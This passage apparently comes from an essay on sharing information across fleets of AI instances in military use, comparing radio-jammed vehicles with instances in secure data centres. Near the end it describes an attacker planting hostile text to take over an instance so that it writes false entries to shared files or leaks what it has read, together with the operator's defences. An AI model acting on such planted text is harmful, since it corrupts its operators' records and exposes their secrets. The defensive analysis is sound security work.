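Compartments can also cause suspicion, which in human organizations is close to fear, as in Amirouche's purge of the FLN. Headquarters can restart a suspected AI instance without harming anyone, so acting on a mistaken suspicion would be much less terrible. But suspicion spreads further among identical copies, because if an enemy turned one of a hundred instances by exploiting a flaw in the weights, the same attack may work on the other ninety-nine.

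### A fleet under jamming

The argument is strongest for the fleet in the vehicles when the enemy jams its radios. Capture is likely, the plan can't change quickly because updates don't arrive, and nobody can ask for missing facts.

Jamming also makes captures harder to notice. Suppose that on a given night each vehicle has a 1% chance of capture, which silences it, and that jamming silences 30% of the rest. About 31 of the hundred vehicles then go silent, and on average the enemy has captured only one of them. If headquarters canceled the credentials and plans of every silent instance, it would disable about thirty uncaptured instances to stop one captured one. If it waited, the enemy could exploit the captured one until morning. Without jamming, if ordinary faults silenced only 1% of the other vehicles, about half of the silent ones would be captured, and it would be sensible to treat them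 all as captured.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, warns more generally that AI has succeeded in commerce under conditions that war tends to destroy, such as plentiful data and stable rules. It cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on the American plan to shoot down missiles automatically. Parnas objected that military software became reliable only because people kept fixing it in the field. The military flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and computer trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such fixes. Similarly, headquarters can't correct a jammed instance's mistakes until the link returns. The instance can adapt to surprises far better than the software of the 1980s could, but only with what it already has.

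The operator therefore has to choose what to load before the columns leave, when information is both most useful to an isolated instance and most likely to reach the enemy. As with the order to guard the second bridge, telling an instance the purpose of its task helps it adapt, but also helps whoever captures it.

Compartments cause only part of this friction. Even if every instance started with the same context, jamming would leave their information out of date within hours, because each would see different things and have no way to pass them on. Compartments also deprive the instances of background they could have carried with them. Still, the copies keep some advantages over human crews with broken radios. If instances 70 and 71 reached the same destroyed bridge with the same orders, they would probably choose the same detour, so they could meet again without exchanging a message. However,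 all forty columns might also end up on one narrow road.

### A fleet in secure data centres

Now suppose all hundred instances run in a few guarded buildings and do office work for the army, such as planning purchases and writing software. Nobody is going to ambush them, and the links between them are fast and hard to jam. The argument for compartments fails here because it assumes a risk of capture, and the operator has little reason to fear that someone will steal a computer and read an instance's context from it.

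Even without compartments, such a fleet has some friction. Schneier and Sanders describe Anthropic's lessons from a research tool in which a lead agent sends others to find information. Running the agents in parallel improved speed by 90%, but Anthropic found that current groups of agents are a poor fit for jobs in which all of them need the same context or depend heavily on one another. One remedy was a common file system, where agents leave their results for others to read directly instead of passing everything through the lead agent. A fleet under threat of capture would have to restrict this kind of sharing.

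An attacker who can't reach the machines in a data centre may still take control of an instance by planting hostile text, then make it write false entries in the shared files or leak what it has read there. The operator can guard against false entries by restricting who may write to the shared files while letting every instance read them, which preserves most of the shared context. To stop leaks, the operator can put checks on the few channels that lead out of the data centres, and instances could still ask one another anything.

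These protections all fail if someone gets inside, for example by bribing an administrator. Because every instance can read everything, access to one would expose the whole fleet's information. An operator with a few secrets that would be disastrous to leak could keep those in compartments and share the rest. Only the instances that handle those secrets would then have the friction of a need-to-know office.
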